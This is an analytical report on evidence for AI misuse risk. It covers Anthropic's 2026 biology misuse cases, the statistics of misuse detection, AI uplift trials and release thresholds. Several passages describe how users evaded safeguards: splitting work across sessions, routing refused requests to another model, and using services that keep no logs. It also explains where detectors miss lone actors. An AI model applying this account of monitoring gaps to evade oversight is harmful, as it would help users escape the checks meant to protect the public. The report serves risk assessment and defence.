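Anthropic found the first case in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with the grant application. The proposed work would have altered the virus in ways that could make it more harmful. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

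Anthropic gives less detail about what first drew its attention to the other four cases. In the smallpox-family case, the account shared internet connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. In the last two, Anthropic banned the users for breaking its rules on location. Account information therefore mattered even where the content filters had let the work through.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. Work on how a virus becomes dangerous can help people recognize a natural threat, and venoms and toxins are a source of medicines. The company sees the cases as evidence that researchers with links to "state actors of concern" regularly get round its restrictions to do work with both beneficial and harmful uses, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude. It wants developers to verify who their users are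 before offering the most advanced biological help, and to keep enough data to investigate misuse.

Some of the coverage is less careful than that conclusion. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents the scientists' purpose as settled, although the article explains that vaccine research can look much like weapons work. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports more accurately that Anthropic blocked the accounts. But Anthropic did so after the fact, and in three cases its filters had let most or all of the work through.

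Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgement, because the company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most technical details. It had reason to, since exposure could endanger the scientists and technical details could help others. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the report appeared two days after an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over safety concerns, and while the company was planning to sell shares to the public. The timing is a reason to want independent review, though it does not make the cases false. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks.

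Other developers have published little that can be compared with these five cases. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. The reports it cites from rivals are about the unauthorized use of a model's answers to train a competing model. Google published a report on that subject earlier in 2026. Without biology cases from a second company, nobody can tell whether Claude attracts unusually many such users or Anthropic has looked harder for them.

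### Why an attempt does not show uplift

A record can prove that someone asked a model for help and got it, but it doesn't show what the person would have done without the model. Anthropic judged that Claude had given the bird flu researcher limited help, mainly with routine work on data analysis and study design. That seems plausible, since the models were weak and the researcher worked at a credible institution, but without a control group it is still an expert's estimate.

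The smallpox-family case shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that writing the application would have taken 40 hours without AI and two hours with a competing model. Opus 5 took one hour, so it would have saved 39 hours compared with no AI but only one hour compared with the competing model. The record contains only the hour Opus 5 took. It also doesn't show whether writing applications was what held the research back.

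Usage data give stronger evidence when the harm happens through the model itself. In another case in the same report, a company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, and Claude sent about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic could count the deceptive conversations without estimating what a plan might lead to. How much harm Claude added is still uncertain because the company already used other developers' models for parts of the scheme and, without Claude, might have used one of them for the conversations too.

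### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a developer reviews a million randomly chosen conversations for a certain kind of misuse and finds none. How common could that misuse still be? The answer depends on how many cases the detector misses. If r is the share of conversations that involve the misuse, d is the chance that the detector catches such a conversation, and n is the number reviewed, then:

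chance of finding none = (1 − r × d)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−n × r × d)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when n × r × d is about 3, so the limit is about 3 / (n × d). With a million conversations and a detector that catches half the cases, the limit is 3 / 500,000, or six per million.

| Share of cases the detector catches | Upper limit per million conversations | Cases that limit allows in 100 million conversations |
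|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 300 |
| 50% | 6 | 600 |
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a review of a million conversations could find no cases even if a service with 100 million conversations a day had 600 cases daily. That might be an excellent result for spam, whereas even a single case of help with a weapon could matter.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If reviewers pick 50,000 accounts at random and read 20 conversations from each, the million conversations come from only 50,000 users. If the reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each misuser and find none, there could still be about 120 misusers per million accounts.

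The detector's catch rate is the hardest figure to know. Developers can plant harmful conversations and count how many it catches, but they can plant only the kinds they think of. Tamkin and colleagues found signs that the rate varies a lot by type of content when they compared flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an extremely violent and sexual novel, but only 31% in a group about role-play with sensitive themes. These figures only approximate catch rates, because another model supplied the ratings and some conversations in each group may have been acceptable.

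People who hide their purpose are even harder to catch. In several of the weapons cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, users split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed their aim. A detector that reads one conversation at a time may catch almost none of these users. Clio's ordinary version discards small groups, so it will never report a person acting alone. For that person d is zero, and reviewing more conversations cannot set an upper limit. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare behaviours.

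False alarms can make misuse look more common than it is. Suppose six conversations in every million are harmful, and the detector catches half of them but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. In a million conversations, it will flag three harmful ones and about a thousand harmless ones. The number of flags is therefore a very poor measure of misuse, and staff have to investigate a flagged conversation before they can count it as a case.

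### Counts without denominators

Even a confirmed count is hard to interpret on its own. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling in reported harms could mean that systems fail more often, people report more failures, detection has improved, or twice as many people are using AI. Regulators can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven, but most other uses of AI have no agreed measure of how much the system is used.

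Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. This rise does not show that misuse grew eightfold. The company does not give the total number of accounts alongside these figures or divide the bans by reason, and the bans include those for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as for harmful requests. One operator can also open thousands of accounts, so 11.4 million accounts may represent far fewer people.

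Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were mistaken, because some innocent users probably never appealed and people running thousands of fake accounts had little reason to.

The best denominator depends on the question. Cases per million conversations would help estimate reviewers' workload, and cases per million users would show how common misusers are. For biology, cases per thousand users who do advanced biology might be more informative than either. In its September report, Anthropic says it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without the number of accounts or conversations searched, nobody can calculate a rate from the 35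 or compare it with a later search.

### Use that leaves no record

A developer sees only the part of a project that passes through its own service. In the chikungunya case, the platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's records would therefore contain mainly the harmless requests, and the competitor's records would contain the rest without that context. The platform also reached Claude through a service that does not keep conversations, so there was no record of part of the work to search afterwards.

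Models with downloadable weights can leave developers with even fewer records of use. One of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved a consultant who used Claude to help build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't observe or stop the system's use. If people with harmful aims move from online services to local models, developers will count fewer cases of misuse even though misuse has not fallen.

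Safeguards also affect what appears in the records. Except for one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reported. Few people may have wanted to misuse them, or the filters may have driven away those who did. The bird flu case supports the second explanation, since the researcher did the work on older, less guarded models. Restricted access to the Mythos models may also have reduced the number of cases.

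Having few recorded cases of misuse is a risky argument for weaker safeguards, because the safeguards may be the reason there are so few. Suppose 1,000 people would ask an unguarded model for dangerous help, but safeguards discourage 900 of them from trying. If the detector catches half of the remaining 100, the developer records 50 cases. If the developer then removes the safeguards because 50 seems manageable, the other 900 will ask too. The developer can find out what those people could get from the model by testing it with its safeguards off, but not from the records.

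### Who controls the data

Developers decide which records to analyse and which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from sharing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about a company's customers. Misuse reports are more selective still: Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

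In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude's usage data. It believes no AI company had done this before. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 chat conversations, and METR studied about 250,000 coding conversations from before and after the release of a new model. Anthropic paid for the analysis, left out data from business customers and from those who connect their own software to Claude, and reviewed every group of conversations before sharing the results.

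The pilot lets outsiders choose the questions, which is an improvement, but Anthropic still controls the data and the tool. Its review protects privacy but also gives it a chance to withhold embarrassing results. Vetted researchers could do more if they were allowed to test the detectors with planted cases and see which groups the company had removed. Even without more outside access, developers could publish how many conversations they searched for each misuse report and what share of planted cases their detectors caught.

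## Field experiments in workplaces and schools

Usage records show what people ask a model to do, but not what they would have achieved without it. Field experiments estimate that difference in ordinary conditions. Researchers randomly choose which programmers, classes or tasks get the tool, let people carry on with their usual work, and compare the results. Participants have real deadlines and grades, and they are free to ignore the tool.

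The existing field experiments concern everyday work and study, mostly programming and teaching. Nobody can run one on misuse, but these are still useful for judging risk because they show how widely access to a model, use of it and benefit from it can diverge.

### METR's trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Because METR randomized tasks instead of people, it could compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered less.

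Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, and the result also surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is now of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because Anthropic's survey of its users and its exercise for Mythos 5.2 both relied on similar self-estimates. Those estimates may well be right, but the developers in METR's trial were also confident when they misjudged their speed.

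METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial failed to give a reliable answer. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

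These figures probably understate the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

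Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five, cutting the total from 100 hours to 55. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10% instead of 45%. Randomization cannot correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

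The comparison between submitted tasks had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

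#### Comparing a new model with an old one

METR has since tried a design in which everyone has access to AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

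The fixed task stops participants from choosing work that suits one condition, and nobody has to give up AI. But the pilot measures the gain over an older model, not uplift over having no model. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them about 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). Measuring the 1.5 would still require a group without AI. A set task is also less realistic than the developers' own projects, and realism is part of what makes a field experiment valuable.

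METR has also studied AI's effect on research from inside a company. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check them properly. Much of the withheld evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access to a company's records does not replace a control group.

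### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools can often maintain a control group more easily than software projects can, because they decide which classes get a new tool. Three trials reported in 2026 reached very different conclusions. They measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of students' scores or grades. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

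Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. The trial randomly assigned about half the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini, which was set to guide students instead of simply giving answers. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs for about 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most.

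Google ran this trial of its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance, and an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. Google also trained the teachers of both groups, so the training alone should not explain the gain. Google equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large because the conversion implies that a typical year's progress in comparable countries is only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD.

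*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied remedial mathematics sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. In each school, one or two of the three grades were randomly selected to use Khan Academy, an online practice service, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by about 0.06 SD per school year over the whole trial and by 0.08 SD in the second year.

Students rarely used Khanmigo, the AI tutor, even though it was one click away. In the second year, 96% of students with matched records sent it at least one message, but the median student contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Practice with Khan Academy raised scores by about 0.007 SD per hour, which is within the range an earlier study found without the tutor. The practice exercises could therefore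 account for the whole gain, although Oreopoulos and Low cannot rule out that the tutor contributed.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The university wanted evidence before offering its AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Fifteen of the instructors were randomly assigned to add the assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower and recorded participation in online course activities 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, final grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

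The number of students makes this result look more certain than it is. Students with the same instructor share lectures and grading standards, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated students. A standard approximation for the effective number is:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of students, m is the number per instructor and ρ is the correlation between results for students with the same instructor. With 2,379 students, about 79 per instructor and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the trial would be about as precise as one with 270 students whose results were uncorrelated. Instructors also gave the grades, so a few strict graders in the group with the assistant could make the assistant look harmful.

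Differences between the three products and settings probably explain part of the disagreement. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini. In Maryland, students could ignore the assistant, and at the end of term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer. The Tennessee control group often used other mathematics software, which would reduce any extra benefit from the tutor. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since a true effect of 0.1 SD would fit both the Tennessee and the Sierra Leone results.

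Other research points to a modest average benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combines 14 earlier studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 SD (interval 0.08 to 0.29). In November, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported a gain among 7,200 students whose instructors had designed their own AI tools, but no change in engagement or satisfaction. That trial makes it hard to generalize the Maryland result to AI in universities as a whole.

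### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

All three trials randomized an offer of AI. The effect of an offer is useful to a school deciding whether to buy a tool, because some students will ignore whatever it buys. But a small average effect could mean that the tool does little for anyone or that it helps a few users a great deal. To separate these possibilities, researchers can divide by the increase in use, much as they can correct for secret use of AI in a control group:

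effect among users = effect of the offer / (share using the tool with the offer − share using it without)

Suppose a school offers a tutor to a group of its students, 20% of the group uses it, and the offer raises the group's average score by 0.05 SD. If nobody in the control group uses the tutor, the implied gain among users is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25 SD. If 5% of the control group uses it, the implied gain is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33 SD. This gain applies only to students who use the tutor because of the offer, not to those who would have used it anyway.

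As with that correction, the offer must affect people only through their own use of the tool. Suppose the tutor frees the teacher to spend more time with the 80% of students who don't use it, and their scores rise by 0.02 SD. They contribute 0.016 SD to the average gain, leaving 0.034 SD from the users, so the users' true gain is 0.17 SD instead of 0.25 SD. If the tutor distracts the teacher and the other students' scores fall by 0.02 SD, the users' true gain is 0.33 SD.

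Here is the same division for the three trials, with the figures that Google and Oreopoulos and Low report and a calculated figure for Maryland:

| Trial | Effect of the offer | Measure of use | Implied effect among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | +0.26 SD | 69% reached 12 hours | +0.38 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low, second year | +0.08 SD | 61% were still in the remedial programme | +0.14 SD |
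| Liu and colleagues, all courses | −0.29 SD | About 15% used the assistant at least once | −1.9 SD |

The figure for Sierra Leone is probably too high. Dividing by the share of students who reached 12 hours assumes that the others gained nothing, even if they used Gemini for 11 hours. Google also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, or about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, which is half as much. The hourly figure seems more realistic, though it assumes that every hour helps equally.

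The 0.14 SD effect in Tennessee is for taking part in the whole programme, including the practice exercises. Khan, who founded the service, says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that it is the number to "anchor on". The figure is reasonable for students who stay in the programme for a year, but it does not isolate the effect of the AI tutor. For a school district forecasting its average result, the smaller effect of being offered the programme is the better figure.

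The Maryland figure is hard to believe. A loss of 1.9 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to about the third percentile, and many of the users opened the assistant only once. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that we should have expected no effect from so little use, and that one could reasonably dismiss the findings. The low use rules out the simple explanation that the assistant harmed the students who used it. But the offer may have affected everyone else, for example by suggesting that AI was acceptable in the course and so encouraging students to use other chatbots. We cannot tell from the trial whether this happened or the instructors differed by chance.

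Estimating the effect of use by comparing users with non-users loses the benefit of randomization. Barshay describes a study of another AI mathematics tutor, Goblins, in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. They may have gained from the practice or been more motivated to begin with.

Low use is common even when schools set aside time for a tool. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the young students assigned to use an AI reading tutor on their own never opened it. A disappointing trial result may therefore reflect low use more than limits on what the tool can do.

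### Phased releases as natural experiments

Organizations often give a new tool to some people before others. If the order is unrelated to how well people would have done without the tool, the later groups can serve as a control group until they get it. Researchers call this a natural experiment when they did not arrange the order. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested phased releases as one remedy for the difficulties of uplift trials.

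The usual analysis, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose one office gets an AI tool and its monthly output rises from 100 units to 130, while output at a similar office without the tool rises from 80 to 95. The estimated effect is 30 − 15, or 15 units. This assumes that output at both offices would have grown by the same amount without AI, which may be wrong if the first office got the tool early because it was already growing quickly.

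*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used this method to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that measured only coding speed would have overstated how much the firms gained. However, the firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide.

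An organization can remove that weakness by randomizing the order in which people get access. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports such a study in a course on mathematical proofs, where 75 students got access to an AI support system before another 78 did. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the second group's, after adjustment for earlier work. On an exam without AI, its adjusted score was 2.47 points lower, with an interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. Students may therefore have produced better work with AI without learning more. This design is easier to accept because everyone eventually gets the tool, but it cannot measure effects that appear after the control group gains access.

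### How dating adoption can create a false rise

Researchers often don't know when somebody started using AI. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) estimated this for scientists by using the first month in which an AI-text detector flagged one of their abstracts. They found that scientists posted more papers afterwards. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that this method produces a rise even when AI has no effect.

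A scientist who posts more papers in a month gives the detector more chances to flag one. If the detector has a 20% chance of flagging each paper, the chance of at least one flag is 20% in a month with one paper and 67% in a month with five. The supposed month of adoption therefore tends to be unusually productive. The month before it must contain no flagged papers, so it tends to be unproductive, and the analysis uses it as the baseline.

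Take scientists who average one paper a month throughout, with the number varying by chance (a Poisson distribution). With p at 20%, the formulas in Renault and colleagues' paper give these averages:

| Month | Average papers |
|---|---|
| Just before the first flag | 0.8 |
| Month of the first flag | 1.9 |
| Each later month | 1.0 |

Output appears to rise by 25% after adoption, from 0.8 to 1.0, although nothing has changed. In general, the later average is 1 / (1 − p) times the average in the month before the first flag. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias.

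Renault and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 100,000 authors whose productivity AI did not affect. The standard test wrongly found a positive effect in 99.8% of cases when they used the first flag as the date of adoption, compared with 4.9% when they assigned dates at random. They then reconstructed the original analysis with real papers and replaced the detector's flags with meaningless ones:

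| How the researchers dated "adoption" | Approximate rise in output afterwards |
|---|---|
| First paper flagged by the AI detector | 43% |
| First paper with "data", "paper" or "find" in its abstract | 45% |
| First paper flagged at random | 35% |
| First paper flagged by the detector, using data from before ChatGPT | 12% |

Renault and colleagues argue that a rise in scientists' output after the first flag is not evidence that AI affects output, though they do not claim that AI has no effect. Researchers could avoid the problem by using a date that does not depend on output, such as the day a university bought access for its staff.

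The same error could affect studies of misuse. Suppose a developer assumes that a user began harmful activity with the first conversation its filters flagged. That first flag is more likely to come in a busy week, when the filters have more conversations to check, so the user's activity would seem to rise from that point even if their behaviour had not changed.

### From ordinary use to misuse

Field experiments can measure some harms directly. If an AI assistant makes students learn less, a trial like Maryland's can detect it, because the harm is common and happens during ordinary use. Catastrophic attacks are rare and don't happen during ordinary use, so a field experiment couldn't usefully estimate their probability even if it were ethical.

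Evidence from schools is a poor guide to how much a model would help an attacker. Many students ignore a tutor or ask it for quick answers, whereas an attacker who has sought out a model has a reason to keep using it. Schools also tend to test what students can do after the AI is taken away. An attacker would normally still have it, so the homework results in the proofs course are a closer comparison than the exam results. A model that teaches its user nothing could still give large uplift to someone who only needs the finished work.

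Studies of software firms are more relevant in one respect, because they follow work through several stages and can show where a gain at one stage is lost at the next. But the obstacle in those firms was code review, and an attacker might skip any equivalent check. To learn which steps slow biological work, researchers could randomize access to a model among legitimate laboratories or among their routine experiments. The results would apply to trained staff with colleagues and equipment, but only partly to someone working alone and in secret.

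Field experiments can also show whether access to AI changes what people attempt, which is the part of marginal risk that uplift trials leave out. Some developers in METR's second trial took on different kinds of task when they had AI agents. But estimates of how many more people would attempt harmful projects have to come from investigations of real cases and from judgement.

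## Using the evidence together in a release decision

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of the evidence about it exists. At that point, the developer usually has results from capability tests and sometimes from a small uplift trial, but has usage records only for earlier models. When these sources conflict, the developer needs to know why before deciding how much weight to give each.

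### Why the results disagree

A maximum-capability test measures what a model can do in the hands of skilled testers. An uplift trial measures the model and its users together, so a very capable model can produce little uplift if participants use it badly. Usage records also depend on how many people want to do harm, how many of them the safeguards stop or discourage, and how many of the rest the developer detects.

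Accurate measurements of the same model can give very different results, as an invented example shows. The model alone completes 80% of a set of planning tasks, and people without it complete 10%. Of the people given the model, 40% use it well enough to match its 80%, and the rest gain nothing, so people with the model complete 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%, or 38%, on average. Each year, 50 people want to misuse the model. The safeguards discourage 30 of them, and the developer detects a quarter of the other 20. The capability test therefore gives 80%, the uplift trial gives an increase of 28 percentage points, and the records of real use show five cases a year.

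They also respond to different changes. If a new version completes 90% of the tasks alone, the success rate for people using it rises only from 38% to 42%. If practice doubles the share of people who use the original version well, the rate rises from 38% to 66%, although the model's own score stays the same. A developer that repeated only the capability test would miss this larger increase.

Studies can also disagree because they cover different steps. CSIS contrasts the study in which a model helped people write feasible protocols with the Active Site laboratory trial, which found no significant effect. Both results can be right if most novices fail at a step other than writing the protocol. CSIS adds that actors start with different resources, so the same advice might give a well-equipped laboratory the one thing it lacks but leave a novice far from success.

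| What the studies find | Possible explanations | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, little uplift | People use the model badly; the main obstacle is physical; the internet is already enough; the trial was too small | Read the participants' conversations, then repeat the trial with practised users |
| Low capability, clear uplift | Weak elicitation; refusals; people supply the one step the model cannot do | Retest without safeguards and score each step separately |
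| High uplift, no observed misuse | Few people want to do harm; safeguards work; monitoring misses cases; misuse has moved to other models | Plant harmful conversations to measure detection, and try to defeat the safeguards |
| No clear uplift, but recorded attempts at misuse | The attempts fail; the model saves time without changing success; the trial recruited the wrong kind of person | Investigate the cases and run a trial with people who have similar skills |
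| Little uplift in an old trial, more in a new one | Better models; more experienced users; an easier task | Include the old model in the new trial |
| Low results on every measure | The model lacks the ability; every study shares a blind spot | Try further training and a different threat model |

Positive results generally deserve more weight than negative ones. A model cannot help people in a well-run trial unless it has some useful ability, so clear uplift should override a low capability score. A finding of no uplift has many more possible explanations.

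### From a benchmark score to expected harm

None of these studies measures expected harm, so somebody has to connect their results to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted this for nine kinds of cyberattack. They studied one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in the most detail:

1. **Choose a scenario.** The attackers are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. They break in through software exposed to the internet, then steal and encrypt the victim's data and demand payment.
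2. **Estimate the baseline without AI.** Expected yearly loss is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × the chance of success × the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and all of them must work. The estimates came from incident data, case studies and a specialist's review.
3. **Choose a benchmark for each factor.** The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. It expressed a model's ability as the hardest task the model could complete.
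4. **Ask experts what that ability would change.** Nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor for attackers with an AI able to complete a given task. They gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.
5. **Calculate the total.** A program repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The results form a range of expected losses instead of a single figure.

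The fourth step takes a lot of work. The scenario has ten factors and each benchmark has five chosen tasks, so each expert must make 50 estimates to give a complete set of answers. The team invited 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. Expected losses fell in the other two, but the fall may not be real, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages.

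The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The human experts were not always reliable either. One gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently overlooking the baseline.

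A smaller example shows how modest disagreements grow. Two experts look at the same benchmark score and give these invented estimates:

| Factor | Baseline without AI | Expert A, with AI | Expert B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
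| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $15.8 million | $90 million |
| Increase due to AI | – | $5.8 million | $80 million |

B's estimate of the increase is almost 14 times A's, although none of B's other estimates is more than 1.7 times A's. A rule that allowed up to $20 million of extra expected loss would permit the release on A's figures and forbid it on B's, even though the benchmark score is the same in both cases.

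Better evidence on one factor can narrow the gap between the experts' estimates. If an uplift trial showed that the chance of success rises to 8%, and both experts accepted that result, A's increase would become $11 million and B's $62 million. They would still disagree by a factor of more than five, mostly because of the number of attacks they expect and the damage they think each would do. Investigations of real attacks might settle that disagreement, but another uplift trial would not.

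Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers is still useful because it lets experts find exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason to build such models. A developer could also use one to choose its next study, even if it did not trust the total. The figures are also out of date. Murray and colleagues assumed the best AI could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, but by late 2026 OpenAI's Astra models could break into a hardened company network without help.

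Biology is a harder case because attacks have been so rare. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the record sets an upper bound on the risk so far but offers little else to check a risk model against. A biological version of the table would depend even more on the experts.

### Quick tests for every model, trials twice a year

Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial and wrote about its lessons for METR, proposes checking quick benchmark tests with large trials about twice a year. Separate teams would run the trials, which would become more frequent in later years.

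The work is divided this way mainly because time is short. A developer typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. Benchmarks can be run before release, but they can no longer rule out risk on their own.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would cost about $3.8 million. Righetti compares the trial's cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but much of a benchmark's value lies in showing that models do worse than experts, and most benchmarks lose that value within months. Companies could share the cost of trials, or government institutes could run them.

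A developer could use benchmark scores to apply the results of an uplift trial to other models. If a trial found little uplift from models with a certain score, the developer would have some reason to expect little from another model with a similar score. If the trial found large uplift, the developer could tighten the safeguards on every model scoring at least as high. These inferences are uncertain because models with the same score may differ in how well they explain things to a novice.

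Even if a trial began every six months, a model released just after one started could be in use for ten months before the next trial produced a result, assuming each takes two months to run and two to analyse. Righetti accepts such a delay only if the developer can still restrict the model, the stakes are tolerable and the next trial is not too far off. Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, so the trial would have to come before publication.

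Monitoring after release can catch problems that benchmarks and trials missed. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require incident reports, audit logs, recurring evaluations and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. Monitoring can also improve the next trial. The suspicious biology cases that Anthropic reported in September mostly involved professional researchers, which is a reason to include trained people as well as novices in trials.

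### How three developers make the decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all compare their models with thresholds, but the thresholds describe different things, so the same evidence can count for more at one company than at another.

| Developer and subject | What the threshold describes | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Help with known weapons (CB-1) or new ones (CB-2) | Claude Opus 5.5 has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities | Release with the biological safeguards already used for Fable 5 |
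| OpenAI, cybersecurity | What the model can do | GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level | Release with stronger protections |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert level but not the critical one | Existing protections stay in place |

Anthropic weighs many results together. Its April system card for Mythos Preview presented sessions with experts, two uplift trials and automated tests together. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

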